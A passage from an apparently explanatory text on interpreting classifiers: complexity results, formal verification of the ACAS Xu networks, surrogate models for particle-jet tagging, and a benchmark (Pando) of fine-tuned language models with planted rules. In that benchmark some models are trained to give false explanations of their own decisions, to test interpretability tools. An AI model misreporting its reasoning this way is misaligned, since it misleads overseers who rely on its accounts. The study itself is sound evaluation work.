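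Counting the inputs that get a given decision, by contrast, is easier for a decision tree than for a linear model. A leaf that fixes 3 of 20 binary features covers 2^17 inputs, and summing over the leaves with that decision gives the tree's total. For a linear model, we have to count the combinations of weights that reach a threshold, which is as hard as counting the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding its limit. This counting problem is in the same complexity class for linear models as for neural networks.

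Despite that tie, the count is in some respects easier for linear models than for networks. Barceló and colleagues also show that a fast algorithm can approximate the count for a linear model as closely as you like, and that an exact count is feasible if the weights are small whole numbers. Neither result holds for networks.

Networks are never the easier case because they can reproduce any logical circuit. For yes-or-no inputs, ReLU(1 − x) is "not x", and ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) is 1 only if all three inputs are 1. Stacking such units can produce any logical formula, so a fast method for all networks would also solve the hard problems about formulas. This also limits the equivalence between networks and trees. If every network over yes-or-no features could be turned into an ordinary decision tree in polynomial time, the tree could be used to find the smallest input change that alters the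 decision, which would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

These hardness results all hold even for networks with only a few layers, so the table doesn't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues use finer complexity classes to show that, if those classes really differ, the smallest change is harder to find in networks of 36 layers than in networks of 6, provided the weights don't have too many digits.

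All these results describe the worst case for each type of model, so they don't contradict Lipton's point that a compact network can be more transparent than a deep tree. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right notion of interpretability, and it doesn't take human readers into account. An engineer can use the table to see whether she can count on software to answer a question about any model of a given type.

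### One event or every event

An engineer validating a monitor cares about more than single readings. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) therefore extends the analysis from one event to the whole input space. In the paper, a set of features is a global sufficient reason if its values fix the label for every event. For the pump tree, this set is {T, V, P}. Adding a humidity sensor that the tree never tests would not change the set.

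| Find the fewest features that fix the label | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| for one event | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| for every event | polynomial time | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

Surprisingly, the global task is easier for trees and networks, because there is only one smallest global set, whereas a single event can have very many sufficient reasons. If a panel reports a fault when at least 10 of its 20 alarms have tripped, an event with all 20 tripped has 184,756 sufficient reasons, one for every choice of ten alarms.

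The global set is unique. Suppose two different sets of features, A and B, each fix the label everywhere. Take any two events x and y that agree on the features A and B share. We can build a third event that agrees with x on A and with y on B. It has the same label as x because of A, and the same label as y because of B, so x and y have the same label. The shared features are therefore enough to fix the label. So software can drop features one at a time, in any order, and always arrive at the same set.

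Linear models lose their advantage because the ranking of features only works for a given event. A person can read every weight and still not know which features ever affect the outcome. For example, suppose a model over yes-or-no features reports a fault when 4a + 6b + 10c + d ≥ 13. The feature d has a weight but never changes the label, because it could do so only if the other three terms added up to exactly 12, and no combination of 4, 6 and 10 does. This is easy to check with three weights, but 60 weights have more than 10^18 combinations, and finding out whether any of them adds up to a given target is a classic hard problem known as subset sum.

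However, a global sufficient reason is only a list of features. The engineer could learn from it that the monitor never uses the humidity sensor, but not the pressure at which an alarm goes off. So the lower complexity doesn't mean that a network's complete rule is easier to recover than the reason for one label.

### Restricting the questions to realistic events

Both kinds of reason must hold for all combinations of values, including absurd ones. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, give the example of a small decision tree that classifies images as "0" or "1". A set of pixels may determine the label for every image of a digit, yet not be a sufficient reason, because filling in the other pixels with parts of a cat would change the label.

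The common remedy is to train a second model to recognise realistic inputs and to ignore any input it rejects. Recognising realistic images is often harder than telling a 0 from a 1, so the second model tends to be a neural network. Amir and colleagues prove that adding this network makes all three of the rejected author's questions as hard for a tree or a linear model as they are for a neural network. For example, finding the smallest change for an unchanged tree goes from polynomial time to NP-complete.

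The difficulty of explaining a decision using only realistic inputs depends on how one describes what is realistic. If a second tree screens the inputs, explaining a tree stays in the same complexity class as before. This fits the finding of Izza and colleagues that simple rules about impossible events add no difficulty in principle. With a linear model as the screen, however, even finding the smallest change that alters a linear classifier's decision becomes NP-complete, because two linear conditions together can force a weighted sum to hit an exact value. In the factory, a rule such as "This pump never vibrates above 4 at a pressure of 6 or less" adds little computation to an analysis, while a network trained on past logs to recognise plausible readings could make the analysis intractable.

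### Proving that a label holds throughout a region

Worst-case results don't show how long a given network takes to check, so some researchers run a formal verifier on the network to find out. A formal verifier is a program that takes a network, a region and a claim about the output, and either finds an event in the region that violates the claim or proves that there is none.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented a verifier that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier tools. A network with n units can have up to 2^n combinations of active and silent units, and Reluplex delays splitting the problem into these cases. It treats the input and output of each unit as separate variables and lets them temporarily break the ReLU rule, for instance with an input of −2 and an output of 3. An extended version of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear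 constraints, then repairs the violations one by one. The program splits a unit into an active and a silent case only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

The test case was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had a lookup table that mapped sensor readings to advisories, but it took up more than 2 GB, which was hard to store on certified aircraft hardware. They replaced it with 45 prototype networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The output is one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn or strong right turn. An earlier certification method had used 1.5 million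 simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out a fault at inputs that were not simulated.

| Claim | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | 45 | proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two claims) | 42 each | proved | 11 hours |
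| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed that the network disagreed with the lookup table, as simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain it. In another case, the claim being checked was wrong. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the intruder was far away and slow, but 35 of 36 networks violated this. The networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, which on reflection was acceptable.

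The engineers now know that the network advises "strong right" throughout a region where the intruder is on the left. No sample of events could make them this certain, but they had to supply the rule themselves. The verifier confirmed it through 58,914 case splits, and nobody would learn how the network works by reading them. The proof also doesn't show how far the region could extend before the advisory changes. Where a region contains several labels, an engineer has to guess the boundary, submit her guess to the verifier and correct it with each counterexample. This may be enough for validation, since she often knows what the label should be, but it doesn't help her discover a rule she hasn't thought of.

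Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers. It monitors the rounding error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct proof. Researchers still build on the algorithm, for example in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for verifying the convolutional networks common in image recognition.

### How far formal explanation now scales

A verifier can also be used to find sufficient reasons. The procedure is the same as for stripping unneeded conditions from a tree's path, except that each check calls the verifier instead of walking through the tree. An image of 784 pixels takes hundreds of calls, and each can be slow.

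In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) reduce the work in two ways. First, they settle for a weaker guarantee, which holds only if the other pixels move a little (by up to 0.05 in one set of tests), whereas a true sufficient reason holds whatever values those pixels take. Second, they free pixels in batches, which needs care because features that are safe to free separately may not be safe to free together. In the pump tree, at T = 90, V = 5, P = 7, the engineer can free either T or V alone and the label stays "fault". If she frees both, the label can change to "normal", because the pump could then be cool and steady.

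FAME handles this by computing an upper limit on how much each pixel could help a rival label, then adding up those limits. Suppose a rival trails by 10 points, and three pixels could close the gap by at most 2, 7 and 3. Freeing the first two is safe, because together they close at most 9. Freeing all three might close 12, so the program keeps one fixed. After each batch, it recalculates the limits, which become tighter, and checks whether it can free more pixels. The limits are deliberately pessimistic, so the result may include pixels that don't matter, but the guarantee holds. An exact verifier can then remove the unnecessary pixels.

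On a small convolutional network for traffic signs, FAME's fast stage alone took 7.4 seconds and left an average of 322 pixels in the explanation. VERIX+, the best earlier method, took 185 seconds and left 338. On another traffic-sign network, FAME was about six times faster than VERIX+, but its explanations were slightly larger.

These networks are tiny by current standards. One of them, for handwritten digits, has 20 hidden units, yet its explanations still contain about 224 of the 784 pixels. The largest test used ResNet-2B, a compact network with seven main layers that sorts small colour photographs. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. FAME needed about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU and freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels. With the final stage included, the reported average was only 241. Boumazouza and colleagues describe these as the first formal explanations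 for such a complex architecture. A person who receives one learns that the label will not change if a particular set of more than half the pixels stays the same and the rest change only slightly. The proof covers one photograph and its near copies, and does not give her a rule she could compare with what she knows about cats and lorries.

In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) give up certainty to get shorter explanations. They look for a set K of at most k features that nearly determines the label across the whole input space. To measure the error of K, they draw a random input x and a second random input z that agrees with x on K. The error is the probability that x and z get different labels. If it is 0, K is a global sufficient reason.

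Their algorithm only needs to query the classifier, not see its weights. It breaks the classifier's behaviour down into contributions from single features and from combinations of features, and keeps the large contributions. It then discards features with little influence and tries every set of k features from those that remain. With high probability, the set it returns is within a chosen margin of the best possible one.

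The attention to combinations matters for rules like the odd-number alarm panel, where an alarm's state doesn't help predict the label unless you know the state of all the others. A greedy search, which adds the most useful single feature at each step, has no basis for choosing one there. Koriche and Bounia built a harder version with one decoy feature that is useful alone. Their algorithm found the right set in all 40 runs. The greedy search chose the decoy and got stuck in 28 of the 30 runs with three or more features to find.

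The new algorithm's advantage was much smaller on real data. On nine datasets with 8 to 20 features, using networks with 100 hidden units, it found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, and the greedy search did so in 211. But the greedy search's error was never more than 0.018 above the best set's, and it finished in a fraction of a second. The new algorithm took between 4 and 41 minutes for sets of five features, and it needs several hours when there are about 60 features to choose from.

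The output is again a list of features, but an engineer can do more with a short list. For COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in the US, the best three tests were whether the person is over 31, whether they have more than two prior offences, and whether they are under 25, with an error of 0.138. Three yes-or-no tests divide the input space into eight regions, and anyone can query the network in each region and write down the most frequent label. The error implies that this eight-row table would match the network's label in between 86% and 93% of cases.

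Koriche and Bounia assume that features vary independently, so their random draws include impossible defendants who are both over 31 and under 25. Two of the eight rows describe only such defendants, and the fidelity on real defendants could be higher or lower than the calculated range. They list the independence assumption as a limitation, and extending the method to dependent features remains an open problem.

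## Translating an opaque classifier into quantities experts understand

A person learns little from an explanation that lists 224 pixels, because she has no expectations about any single pixel. Some researchers therefore look for quantities that experts already reason with, and describe the network in those terms instead of its own inputs. They use these quantities to build a surrogate, a simpler model that should give the same labels as the network. Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2021) did this in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space* for a neural network that sorts jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions.

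### Sorting particle jets

When protons collide at the Large Hadron Collider, quarks and gluons fly out. They cannot exist alone, so each turns into a narrow spray of other particles called a jet. A W boson, one of the carriers of the weak nuclear force, can decay into two quarks. If the boson is moving fast enough, the two sprays overlap and the detector records a single jet with two clumps of energy. A jet from one quark or gluon usually has one clump. The classifier has to distinguish W jets (the signal) from ordinary ones (the background).

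The classifier's input is a 32 × 32 pixel image of the jet, in which each pixel holds the momentum that particles deposited there. Earlier work by Whiteson and others had compared a convolutional network trained on such images with six quantities that physicists had designed by hand. The most powerful of the six is the jet's mass, which for jets from W bosons clusters around the boson's mass of 80.4 GeV. The network performed slightly but consistently better than all six combined, and physicists wanted to know what additional information it was using.

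Faucett and colleagues had a practical reason to translate their classifier into quantities physicists understand. Real jets have no labels, so they used five million simulated ones, half of them signal. One program simulated the collisions, another turned the quarks into sprays, and a third imitated the detector. All such programs are approximations, and a network may pick up a quirk of any of them. The quirk would raise the network's accuracy on the test set, which comes from the same programs, and do harm only on real data. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, likewise want scientists to check that a model relies on meaningful patterns and not on artefacts of the data. Physicists can study and calibrate each of a handful of named quantities separately, which is much harder to do with 1,024 pixels.

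### Comparing two classifiers pair by pair

The network gives each jet a score, and a jet counts as a W if its score is above some threshold. The AUC ("area under the curve") is a common measure of performance that doesn't depend on the threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen signal event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen background event. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

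The AUC compares a classifier with the truth. To compare two classifiers with each other, Faucett and colleagues introduced average decision ordering, or ADO. For a random signal event s and a random background event b,

AUC[f] = probability that f(s) > f(b)

ADO[f, g] = probability that f and g put s and b in the same order

Suppose there are two signal events and two background events. Classifier f scores s1 and s2 at 0.9 and 0.6, and b1 and b2 at 0.7 and 0.2. Classifier g scores them at 0.8, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.3, in the same sequence. That gives four pairs:

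| Pair | f | g | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, b1 | 0.9 > 0.7 | 0.8 > 0.5 | yes |
| s1, b2 | 0.9 > 0.2 | 0.8 > 0.3 | yes |
| s2, b1 | 0.6 < 0.7 | 0.75 > 0.5 | no |
| s2, b2 | 0.6 > 0.2 | 0.75 > 0.3 | yes |

f orders three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. g orders all of them correctly and has an AUC of 1. They agree on three pairs, so their ADO is 0.75. It equals f's AUC here only because g is perfect, which makes agreeing with g the same as being right.

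Now let a classifier h score the four events at 0.6, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. Its AUC is also 0.75, but it misorders s1 and b1, while f misorders s2 and b1. Because f and h disagree on both pairs, their ADO is only 0.5, the value for two scores with no consistent relation. So equal performance doesn't show that two classifiers decide in the same way.

The AUC and ADO depend only on the order of the scores, so squaring all of f's scores would leave both unchanged. If the ADO is exactly 1 over all possible pairs, then for every threshold on one classifier there is a threshold on the other that gives identical labels. Fidelity, by contrast, compares labels at one threshold.

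### The search for a seventh quantity

Faucett and colleagues took their candidates from a family called energy flow polynomials. Each is a sum over groups of pixels, in which every term multiplies the pixels' shares of the jet's momentum by the distances between them. With 509 patterns of multiplication and 15 settings for the exponents, there were 7,635 candidates, or 7,545 without duplicates. The search works like this:

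1. Train a small neural network on the quantities chosen so far, here the six known ones.
2. Collect the signal–background pairs that this small network and the convolutional network order differently.
3. For each candidate, compute how often it agrees with the convolutional network on those pairs, and add the one that agrees most.
4. Retrain the small network with the new quantity, and repeat until the two networks agree closely enough.

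The second step matters because a candidate that largely repeats the jet's mass would agree with the convolutional network on most pairs and still add nothing. The search follows the network instead of the simulation's true labels because some W jets look just like ordinary ones, and no classifier can order those pairs correctly. A search guided by the true labels keeps returning to these pairs. When Faucett and colleagues tried this, starting from only the jet's mass and momentum, the AUC never rose above 0.951, while the search guided by the network reached 0.9528 from the same start.

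The winning candidate for the seventh quantity was

Σ z_a² z_b² z_c² z_d² √(θ_ab θ_bc θ_ac θ_ad)

where the sum runs over all choices of four pixels a, b, c and d, z is a pixel's share of the momentum, and θ is the distance between two pixels. Squaring the shares gives more weight to energetic particles. A term is zero unless a, b and c are three different places, so a jet with all its energy at two points would score zero. The quantity thus measures how far a jet departs from the two-clump shape expected of a W. Nobody had considered it in the earlier literature.

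The table shows this result and those of some other surrogates.

| Classifier | Inputs | AUC | ADO with the convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 1,024 pixels | 0.9531 | 1 |
| Six known quantities | 6 | 0.9504 | 0.971 |
| The six and the new one | 7 | 0.9528 | 0.971 |
| Mass, momentum and seven polynomials | 9 | 0.9528 | 0.974 |
| Mass, momentum and 486 polynomials | 488 | 0.9535 | 0.978 |

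Adding the seventh quantity closed the performance gap to within the statistical uncertainty, but the ADO stayed at 0.971 to three decimal places. The new surrogate sorts jets as well as the network does, but it imitates the network no more closely than the old surrogate did.

### What the remaining 3% means for a region

An ADO of 0.971 means that the surrogate and the network order 2.9% of pairs differently. Exactly one of the two models is right on each of these pairs. Because their AUCs are almost equal, each model must be right on about half of them, or 1.4% of all pairs. The network misorders 4.7% of all pairs, so the surrogate corrects about 30% of the network's mistakes and makes almost as many new ones.

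Faucett and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that the network uses information the seven quantities don't capture. Some of the gap may also be due to chance, because two copies of the same network usually disagree slightly if they start from different random weights. Even 488 inputs left 2.2% of pairs in a different order.

Like overall accuracy, the ADO is an average, so it can be high even if the surrogate often disagrees with the network in one region. Suppose a physicist cares about an unusual kind of W jet that makes up 2% of the signal. Such jets appear in 2% of all pairs, so the surrogate could reverse the network's order on every one of those pairs and the ADO could still be 0.971. She can check for this by computing the agreement for that region alone. This is easy because she can run both classifiers on as many simulated jets as she likes, though the result then applies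 only to simulated jets.

She also doesn't have a rule yet, because the seven quantities still pass through a neural network. That network takes few inputs, but it has three layers of 300 units and more than 180,000 weights. She knows which quantities are enough to match the original network's performance, and she can check whether each is physically sensible, but she doesn't know at what mass, or for what shape, the label changes. She could plot the scores or fit a decision tree to the seven quantities, but the tree would approximate a network that is itself an approximation, and would introduce further disagreements.

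The choice of the seventh quantity is also uncertain. On the disputed pairs, the winning polynomial agreed with the convolutional network 62.07% of the time. The number of active pixels, a stand-in for the number of particles in the jet, came third with 62.05%, a difference well within the uncertainty, and raised the AUC almost as far, to 0.9525. The particle count is a well-known way to tell quark jets from gluon jets, so it describes the background, while the polynomial describes the signal. Faucett and colleagues tentatively interpret these as complementary ways of solving the same problem. A physicist who finds one of these explanations convincing still doesn't know whether the network works that way.

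Theorists also call both quantities unsafe, because they change when a particle splits in two or emits another of very low energy. Theorists can't calculate such quantities in the usual way, so the simulated values depend heavily on the model that turns quarks into sprays. The best safe candidate ranked 5,531st on the list and raised the AUC to only 0.9507. The search has therefore not ruled out an artefact, but physicists now know which measurements to compare with real data.

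*Learning to Identify Electrons* (2020) later applied the method to a network that recognises electrons, and *Creating Simple, Interpretable Anomaly Detectors for New Physics in Jet Substructure* (2022) applied it to one that flags unusual jets.

### Finding a formula for the quantity

Faucett and colleagues could only choose quantities from a list, and they used a neural network to combine them. In *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, Wetzel (2024) instead searches for a single formula. His method builds on symbolic regression, in which an algorithm tries many formulas, modifies and recombines the better ones, and keeps those that fit the data best without becoming too long.

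Classifiers pose a special difficulty because different quantities can produce the same labels. The linear pump monitor reports a fault when 0.06T + 0.5V > 6. It would give exactly the same labels if it tested whether the square root of that sum exceeds √6, or whether its exponential exceeds e⁶. A network trained on the labels may learn any of these versions, or one that no short formula describes. The classifier's quantity can therefore be determined only up to a transformation that preserves the order of the values, which is also why the ADO depends only on order.

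Wetzel writes the network as

F(x) = sigmoid(φ(g(x)))

where g is the readable quantity, φ is the unwanted transformation, and the sigmoid squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. He removes the sigmoid, which leaves f = φ(g), and gets rid of φ by looking at gradients. The gradient of a function lists how fast its value changes with each input, and by the chain rule

∇f = φ′(g) ∇g

At any given point, φ′(g) is a number, so it changes the length of the gradient but not its direction, much as renumbering the contour lines on a map doesn't change which way is uphill. For the pump monitor, the direction is about (0.12, 0.99) everywhere, whether one takes the sum, its square root or its exponential. Wetzel also proves the converse, that if two smooth functions have the same gradient direction everywhere, each is a transformation of the other.

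The algorithm therefore computes the network's gradients at the data points, scales them to length 1, and searches for a formula whose scaled gradients match. Patel and Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, call this symbolic search, since the formula doesn't have to reproduce the network's output. The threshold in the pump rule, 6, is a constant and disappears from the gradient, so someone has to fit it again, which is easy because it is a single number.

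Wetzel tested the method on artificial data with known rules. By his count, in six experiments with two to six features, it recovered the rule's form exactly in four and approximated it well in two. Symbolic regression applied directly to the labels, without a network, found three of the six rules, though it also recovered the thresholds.

In one of the approximate results, the true rule was x1x2 / D > 1, where D = (x3 − x4)² + (x5 − x6)², and the search returned x1x2 − D. Both expressions can label events identically, because the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when x1x2 is greater than D. Wetzel suspects that the algorithm found an approximation to the division. The difference is not a transformation of the ratio, though. With x1x2 = 4 and D = 2, both equal 2, while with x1x2 = 2 and D = 1, the ratio is still 2 but the difference is 1. So the labels alone determine only the boundary between the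 classes and don't identify a quantity, even up to a transformation. Whatever the gradients show away from that boundary depends on the function the network happened to learn there.

A seventh experiment shows that a surrogate fitted only to the labels can miss the rule the network uses. In one class, x1x2 and x3x4 were both above 1, and in the other, both were below 1, so either product is enough to separate the classes. Symbolic regression on the labels returned x1x2, but the network had learned the sum x1x2 + x3x4. The two rules agree almost perfectly on data like these. They disagree on an event with x1x2 = 0.5 and x3x4 = 3, a combination that never occurs in the data. The formula x1x2 > 1 puts it in the low class, while a network that compares the sum with a threshold near 2 puts it in the high class. Anyone who used the formula to validate the network in that region would be checking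 the wrong rule. Wetzel concludes that replicating a network's output is different from interpreting the network.

His own method gets this case right, but the case is a clean problem with only four features. He notes that the method can't capture information spread over several neurons, and that images and categorical data violate some of the assumptions in the proof. The search also needs a list of permitted operations, which in these experiments were the four arithmetic operations, sine and exponential.

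### Building from expert quantities at the start

A classifier that uses expert quantities from the start needs no translation. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) presents one built for the treaty that bans nuclear test explosions. A worldwide network of seismic stations monitors for explosions, and software groups the stations' detections into candidate events. Human analysts later reject more than 58% of these candidates, which often combine signals from small, unrelated events in distant places. The classifier is meant to sort real events from false ones before the analysts see them, in a way the analysts can justify.

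Analysts ask whether the records fit what physics predicts for an event of that size at that place. They also consider stations that recorded nothing, which the software that groups the detections ignores. If a station should have picked up the event but didn't, the event is probably false.

Cohen and colleagues turned this reasoning into a score with three parts:

Σ(detecting stations) log π_s + Σ(silent stations) log(1 − π_s) + Σ(detecting stations) log g_s

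Here π_s is the probability that station s would detect a real event with these properties, and g_s measures how well the arrival time and strength of the station's signal fit the prediction. A silent station that had a 95% chance of detecting the event contributes log 0.05, or about −3. If it had only a 10% chance, its silence contributes log 0.9, or about −0.1, which hardly counts against the event.

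Each part is averaged over the stations concerned and becomes a feature in a logistic regression, a linear model that converts its score into a probability. Cohen and colleagues compared this model with random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees and are too large to read. The test set contained 61,658 candidates from the most recent year of data.

| Model | Inputs | AUC | False events rejected when 95% of real ones pass |
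|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | size, depth and station counts | 0.865 | 30.2% |
| Logistic regression | the same, plus fit of times and strengths | 0.876 | 34.6% |
| Logistic regression | the same, plus fit of detections and silences | 0.925 | 59.2% |
| Random forest | raw station patterns | 0.931 | 64.2% |
| Random forest | raw patterns and all the features above | 0.948 | 71.7% |

Most of the gain comes from the pattern of detections and silences, as the analysts' practice would suggest. The readable model comes close to the random forest on raw data but is well behind the best forest. If false events were as common in the test year as in the whole dataset, using the readable model instead of the best forest would leave analysts with about 4,500 more false events to reject.

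In return, they can look up which part of the score, and even which station, counted against a candidate. They can also control what information the classifier uses. Cohen and colleagues left out an event's location, although it helps predict whether the event is real, because a state could otherwise hide a test in a place where the classifier rates events as less likely to be real. Location still affects the score indirectly through the predicted detections.

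Anyone can read the weighted sum that combines this model's quantities, but some of those quantities depend on opaque models. The detection probabilities π_s come partly from a theoretical formula and partly from a separate random forest for each station. In the jet surrogate, by contrast, physicists can read the quantities but not how the network combines them.

A classifier built on expert knowledge may also inherit the experts' errors. To test this, Cohen and colleagues ran simulations in which every parameter of the expert model was 25% too high or too low. With 10,000 training events, the AUC fell by no more than about 0.007. The simulated expert model still had the right form, however, so this result is only weak evidence about what happens when experts have misunderstood the physics. On the other hand, the readable model is the classifier in use, so nobody has to check how faithfully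 it imitates another model. Doubts about such faithfulness lead some researchers to reject explanations of opaque models altogether.

### Average and local fidelity

The jet surrogate has to approximate the network on all jets, which is harder than approximating it around a single event, as a local surrogate does. Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, built local surrogates for transformers, the type of network behind most current jet classifiers. For each jet, they made 50,000 small changes to the particles' momenta and directions, recorded how the network's scores shifted, and trained a small model to predict those shifts. They then measured R², the share of the variation that the small model explains, on 10,000 further changes.

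For networks with one layer of attention, the mechanism by which transformers relate particles to each other, R² was almost exactly 1. With eight layers, the Particle Transformer, which receives information about pairs of particles directly, had a median R² of 0.990 and a mean of 0.971 for jets from Z bosons, while a plain transformer had a median of 0.852 and a mean of 0.725. The plain transformer's mean is much lower than its median because the surrogates for some jets fit very badly, so the median alone is not a reason to trust the surrogate for every jet. The plain transformers also varied more in accuracy between training runs, which may account for some of the poor fits.

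A surrogate can fit a network well without revealing familiar physics. Laatu and colleagues used the surrogate to rank pairs of particles by how strongly they interact in the network's decision, then compared this ranking with the pairs' contributions to a known measure of how a jet's energy spreads out. The rank correlation was about 0.3 for the Particle Transformer and Z jets, and near zero for the plain transformer. Yet the best networks of the two designs had similar accuracies, 82.8% and 81.9%.

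*Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It compares known quantities with the weights that several explanation methods assign, and concludes that three kinds of network have rediscovered those quantities. The Particle Transformer comes close to functional equivalence with two of them, but only in the part of the input space where they are well resolved. The two papers measure different things, so their results don't strictly contradict each other.

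Gambhir and colleagues make this a general condition. They consider a surrogate explainable as long as physicists understand, in terms of the underlying physics, where it is valid and how it fails. Physicists can't get that understanding from a single fidelity figure, as we saw with the 99% for the pump summary.

Even with region-by-region checks, the result depends on the vocabulary, which people choose. Faucett and colleagues know of no way to automate that choice and doubt that anyone should want to, since the vocabulary gives the result its physical meaning. The vocabulary also limits what a search can find. Two of the best hand-made quantities for W jets are ratios of energy flow polynomials, and the search could not return them because its list contained no ratios.

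If no small set of candidates reproduces the network, physicists learn that something is missing from the list or that the combination is more complicated. A successful search can be more misleading. Suppose the factory's pump monitor had learned to use a maintenance code that engineers usually enter after a pump has run hot. A surrogate limited to temperature, vibration and pressure would imitate the monitor fairly well with a rule about temperature, and an engineer would find that rule reasonable. She would notice the problem only when someone entered the code for a cool pump.

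## Recovering a hidden decision rule from inside a trained network

The surrogate missed the influence of the maintenance code, but an engineer with access to the pump monitor's internals could look for it there. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers do this with neural networks, trying to work out a network's rule from its weights (the numbers fixed in training) and its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for each event).

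Gradient attribution measures how strongly a small change in each input would change the output. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the first network's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers then label these features in words, such as "car brands and models". Circuit tracing builds a graph of how such features influence one another and, ultimately, the output.

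### A benchmark with planted rules

To test such tools, researchers need networks whose rules they already know. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) made 720 of them by fine-tuning (further training) Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. In one of three scenarios, the model reads a short description of a car and answers whether to buy it. Each car has ten fields, of which five have two possible values each (brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition) and five are numbers (year, horsepower, fuel economy, seats and price).

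For each model, Zhong and colleagues generated a random decision tree of depth 1 to 4, which uses as many different fields as its depth. A depth-1 rule can be as simple as "buy if the car is used". They trained the model on 100,000 examples and kept it only if its decisions matched the tree's more than 95% of the time.

A tool may look useful only because the model would state its rule if asked. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a third of the models to add a true explanation to each answer, a third to add a false one, and a third to give only the answer. The false explanations came from a different tree that used none of the same fields, so a model that based its answer on condition might cite the brand.

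They also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let D be the labelled examples, V the model's explanation, X a new input, Y its label and W the tool's output. Then

gain in the best achievable accuracy ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information that W adds about the label once everything else is known. If the explanation already gives the label away, I is zero and no tool can improve on asking.

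In the test, GPT-5.1 received ten random inputs with the fine-tuned model's labels, plus the output of at most one tool for those inputs, and wrote a rule in words. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 other inputs. Accuracy here means agreement with the fine-tuned model, so it measures fidelity.

### What the tools added

The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three scenarios. RelP, or relevance patching, is a refined form of gradient attribution. The logit lens decodes a network's intermediate states as if they were its final output.

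| Added to the ten examples | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | All, no explanation | All, false explanation | All, true explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 96.6 | 90.4 | 70.9 | 60.8 | 79.7 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Plain gradients | 96.6 | 87.7 | 68.5 | 58.6 | 77.9 | 77.6 | 75.8 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 94.1 | 81.3 | 65.9 | 58.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 72.0 |
| Logit lens | 94.6 | 82.8 | 64.6 | 56.6 | 74.6 | 75.5 | 72.8 |
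| Circuit tracing | 92.3 | 79.2 | 65.0 | 57.2 | 73.3 | 75.5 | 70.7 |
| The model's own explanation | 97.0 | 87.1 | 64.2 | 57.3 | 76.4 | 73.1 | 81.8 |
| Nothing | 94.4 | 83.9 | 64.5 | 57.2 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 73.0 |

The single-depth columns are for models without explanation training. The overall averages have a margin of error of about two points either way, so small differences mean little.

When explanations were absent or false, the two gradient methods improved on what GPT-5.1 could infer from the examples alone by roughly 3 to 5 points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain. When explanations were true, asking the model worked best.

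Another baseline was a simple program that drew 200,000 random trees, kept those that fitted the ten examples, and predicted by majority vote. It had no access to the network's internals, but its design used the fact that the rule was a tree, which GPT-5.1's instructions didn't mention. It scored 77.1% on models without explanations and 78.5% on those with false ones. Knowing the form of the rule therefore helped about as much as plain gradients did. Only RelP did clearly better, and only on the models without explanations.

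The gradient methods helped GPT-5.1 more with finding the right fields than with predicting labels. At depth 4, about 81% of the fields it named with RelP's help mattered, compared with 50% without a tool, but its accuracy in predicting labels rose by less than four points. A depth-4 tree has 16 leaves, so ten examples leave at least six of them without an example. GPT-5.1 might therefore know that price matters without knowing at what price the label changes, or in which direction.

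For models whose explanations were absent or false, RelP led by about ten points with only three examples, and its lead narrowed as the number of examples grew. An engineer who can query a monitor without limit would probably gain less from its gradients than she would with three examples.

### Fields that are present and fields that decide

Zhong and colleagues think most of the tools failed because they show which facts the network represents, such as that the text describes a used BMW, but not which of those facts determine the answer. To check this, they scored how prominently each two-valued field appeared in a tool's output for 80 car-purchase models. They then measured how much of the variation in the scores came from differences between fields, and how much from whether the model's rule used the field.

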